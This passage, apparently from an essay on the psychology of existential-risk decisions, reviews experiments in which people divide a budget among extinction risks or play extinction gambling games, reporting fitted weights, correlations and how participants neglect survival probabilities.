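and receives a share of the budget proportional to $e^{w_i}$. The rule treats survival and responsiveness as separate considerations and never divides one by the other. The weight $\beta_s$ measures how far a high survival chance puts people off, and $\beta_a$ how far responsiveness attracts them. The best fit was 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for responsiveness.

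When the researchers fitted the same rule to the best divisions, they got weights of 3.63 and 2.98. Participants gave responsiveness about 80% of the weight it should have had and survival only 27%. In the invented task above, the rule with the participants' weights puts $33 million on A, $47 million on B and $20 million on C, whereas the best division gives the largest sum to a disaster other than B. The resulting survival chance is 7.2%, which is better than with equal shares but well below the best possible 8.8%.

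The fitted rule predicted people's average allocations better than the optimal model did, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.74. Some advantage is to be expected because the researchers tuned the rule's two weights to the data and had nothing to tune in the optimal model, but the rule still did better after they corrected for this. With the right weights, the rule can also approximate the best divisions quite closely (a correlation of 0.87), so people could do much better if they paid more attention to how unlikely survival is, even without calculating any ratios.

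The additive model, in which people add up the survival chances instead of multiplying them, fitted participants' answers poorly. Someone who consistently added them would put all the money on the disaster whose risk it could reduce most, which is B in the invented task, but participants did not do this.

All these figures are averages, which can make people look more cautious than they are. If half the participants put everything on one project and the other half put everything on another, the average would be an even split that nobody chose. The results are therefore better evidence about how a group divides its money than about how any one person reasons.

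### The same tasks in different words

People might have neglected survival because the instructions described everything in terms of disaster, or because they found the ratio hard to work out. In January 2024, Elga and colleagues gave the same 120 tasks to two new groups. The first group saw the chance of *avoiding* each disaster, with and without the whole budget. The second also saw the factor by which the budget would multiply that chance. In the invented task, the factors would be 3 for A, 2 for B and about 1.3 for C. The factor is higher when complacency is lower, so it shows which disaster should come first, but not how much of the budget each should get.

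Neither version helped. The optimal model's correlation with people's allocations was 0.52 in both groups, down from 0.74, and the weight on survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% of that group dropped out or failed the attention check, compared with about a third in each of the other versions. The 492 who remained presumably understood the task better than those who failed, but they still allocated the money badly.

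Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made no significant difference, partly because a test of the average allocations found a difference of exactly zero. The test had to give that result, because the three shares in every task add up to one and so average a third however people divide the money. The correlations between the versions, from 0.83 to 0.90, are better evidence that people answered in much the same way. The drop in the weight on survival suggests that the new wordings may even have done some harm.

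Comparing projects by their risk reduction per dollar misleads people when survival chances multiply. The researchers instead propose that decision-makers choose between complete budgets, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain. In the invented task, they would see "$75 million, $25 million, nothing: 8.8% chance of survival" next to "equal shares: 6.8%", and would not have to multiply anything. This seems sensible, but neither experiment tested it, and someone would still have to work out which budgets to offer.

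### Would the mistake matter for real risks?

The participants were members of the public. The $100 million was imaginary, and everyone received the same $3 regardless of their answers. Elga and colleagues say that the study needs repeating with policymakers. They also point out that real projects usually have diminishing returns, so the first million dollars spent on a project improves safety more than the last. In that case, splitting money among projects is often wise, and people who do it in an experiment may be following a habit that works well elsewhere.

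The risks in the tasks were also far higher than most published estimates. The researchers drew survival chances and reductions at random between 1% and 99%, and kept only combinations in which the budget could not remove a risk completely. On average, humanity had about a one in three chance of surviving each disaster. Elga has accepted that baseline survival makes little difference when every risk is small. The participants' biggest mistake, neglecting survival, would therefore hardly matter for someone who accepts Ord's figures.

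Spreading the money too evenly could still reduce the risks by less than the same budget allows. Suppose the risk is 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics, and a budget could take two percentage points off the first or one point off the second. If returns are proportional to spending, all the money should go to reducing the AI risk, which raises the chance of surviving both by 1.9 points. If the rule fitted to the first experiment also holds for two small risks, people would put only 70% of the money there, raising the chance by 1.6 points. That split could still be reasonable to someone who thinks returns diminish quickly.

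Participants also knew every probability exactly, while a real funder has to estimate them. If people pull their estimates towards 50%, as in the sampling model, that alone would lead them to spend more evenly across the risks. With the numbers used earlier, a 90% risk would look like 82% and a 10% risk like 18%. Reducing the larger risk by one percentage point is worth nine times as much as reducing the smaller one by the same amount, but it would seem worth less than five times as much.

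### Playing for real money when extinction ends the game

Other experiments tie people's pay to their survival in a game. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose a hundred times between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one paid one penny half the time. The risky one paid ten pence 47.5% of the time but carried a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. One group kept their earlier winnings after extinction, and the other lost everything.

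For players who keep their winnings, extinction costs only what they would have earned later. A risky choice earns 4.25 pence more on average than a safe one but has a 5% chance of ending the game, so it is worth taking when the remaining trials are worth less than 85 pence. The best plan is therefore to play safe for the first 56 trials and take the risk in the last 44. A player who follows this plan goes extinct about nine times in ten, but usually late, when there is little left to earn. Players who can lose everything do better by taking risks early and becoming more careful as their winnings grow.

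Participants broadly understood the difference. Halfway through, those who could keep their winnings chose the risky lottery an estimated 47% of the time, and those who could lose everything chose it 10% of the time. The first group rightly took more risks towards the end, but stayed far from the best strategy. The second group came close to its own best strategy. *Decision making under extinction risk*, which reports three experiments with the same kind of task, also found that people's strategies were fairly good overall. But participants chased their losses, responded too little to how much was at stake, and neglected the earnings they would lose through extinction. All three errors would matter for existential risk, where most of what humanity could lose lies in the future.

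*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* let players pay to reduce their risk of extinction. They faced a hundred trials, with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and going extinct wiped out their whole bonus and any chance to earn more. Every two pence they spent in a trial halved the risk for that trial. These risks are much closer to published estimates than those in the study by Elga and colleagues, but they recur a hundred times. At a constant 5%, a player who never paid for protection would have a 0.6% chance of surviving all hundred trials.

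The first two pence a player spends take five percentage points off a 10% risk but only 1.25 points off a 2.5% risk. Suppose the player has £1 to lose, counting both the bonus so far and what they can still expect to earn. Cutting a 10% risk to 5% is then worth about five pence, and cutting it again to 2.5% is worth another 2.5 pence. Each cut is worth more than the two pence it costs, so the player should pay for both. They should pay two pence to reduce a 5% risk but nothing to reduce a 2.5% risk, because halving it saves only 1.25 pence on average. A player who always paid two pence would therefore spend too much on 2.5% risks and too little on 10% risks.

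The study found that participants invested too much against small risks and too little against larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the amount they stood to lose changed during the game. As in the experiments by Elga and colleagues, people responded too weakly to the size of each risk. Since these players had their own earnings to lose, imaginary money can't fully explain the weak response.

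Each player in these games paid for protection that benefited only that player. A country that reduces an existential risk also protects everyone else, so it may prefer to let others pay. *Stage 1 Registered Report* proposes comparing people who face an extinction risk alone with groups who share one, in a game where each group member can let the others pay for safety.
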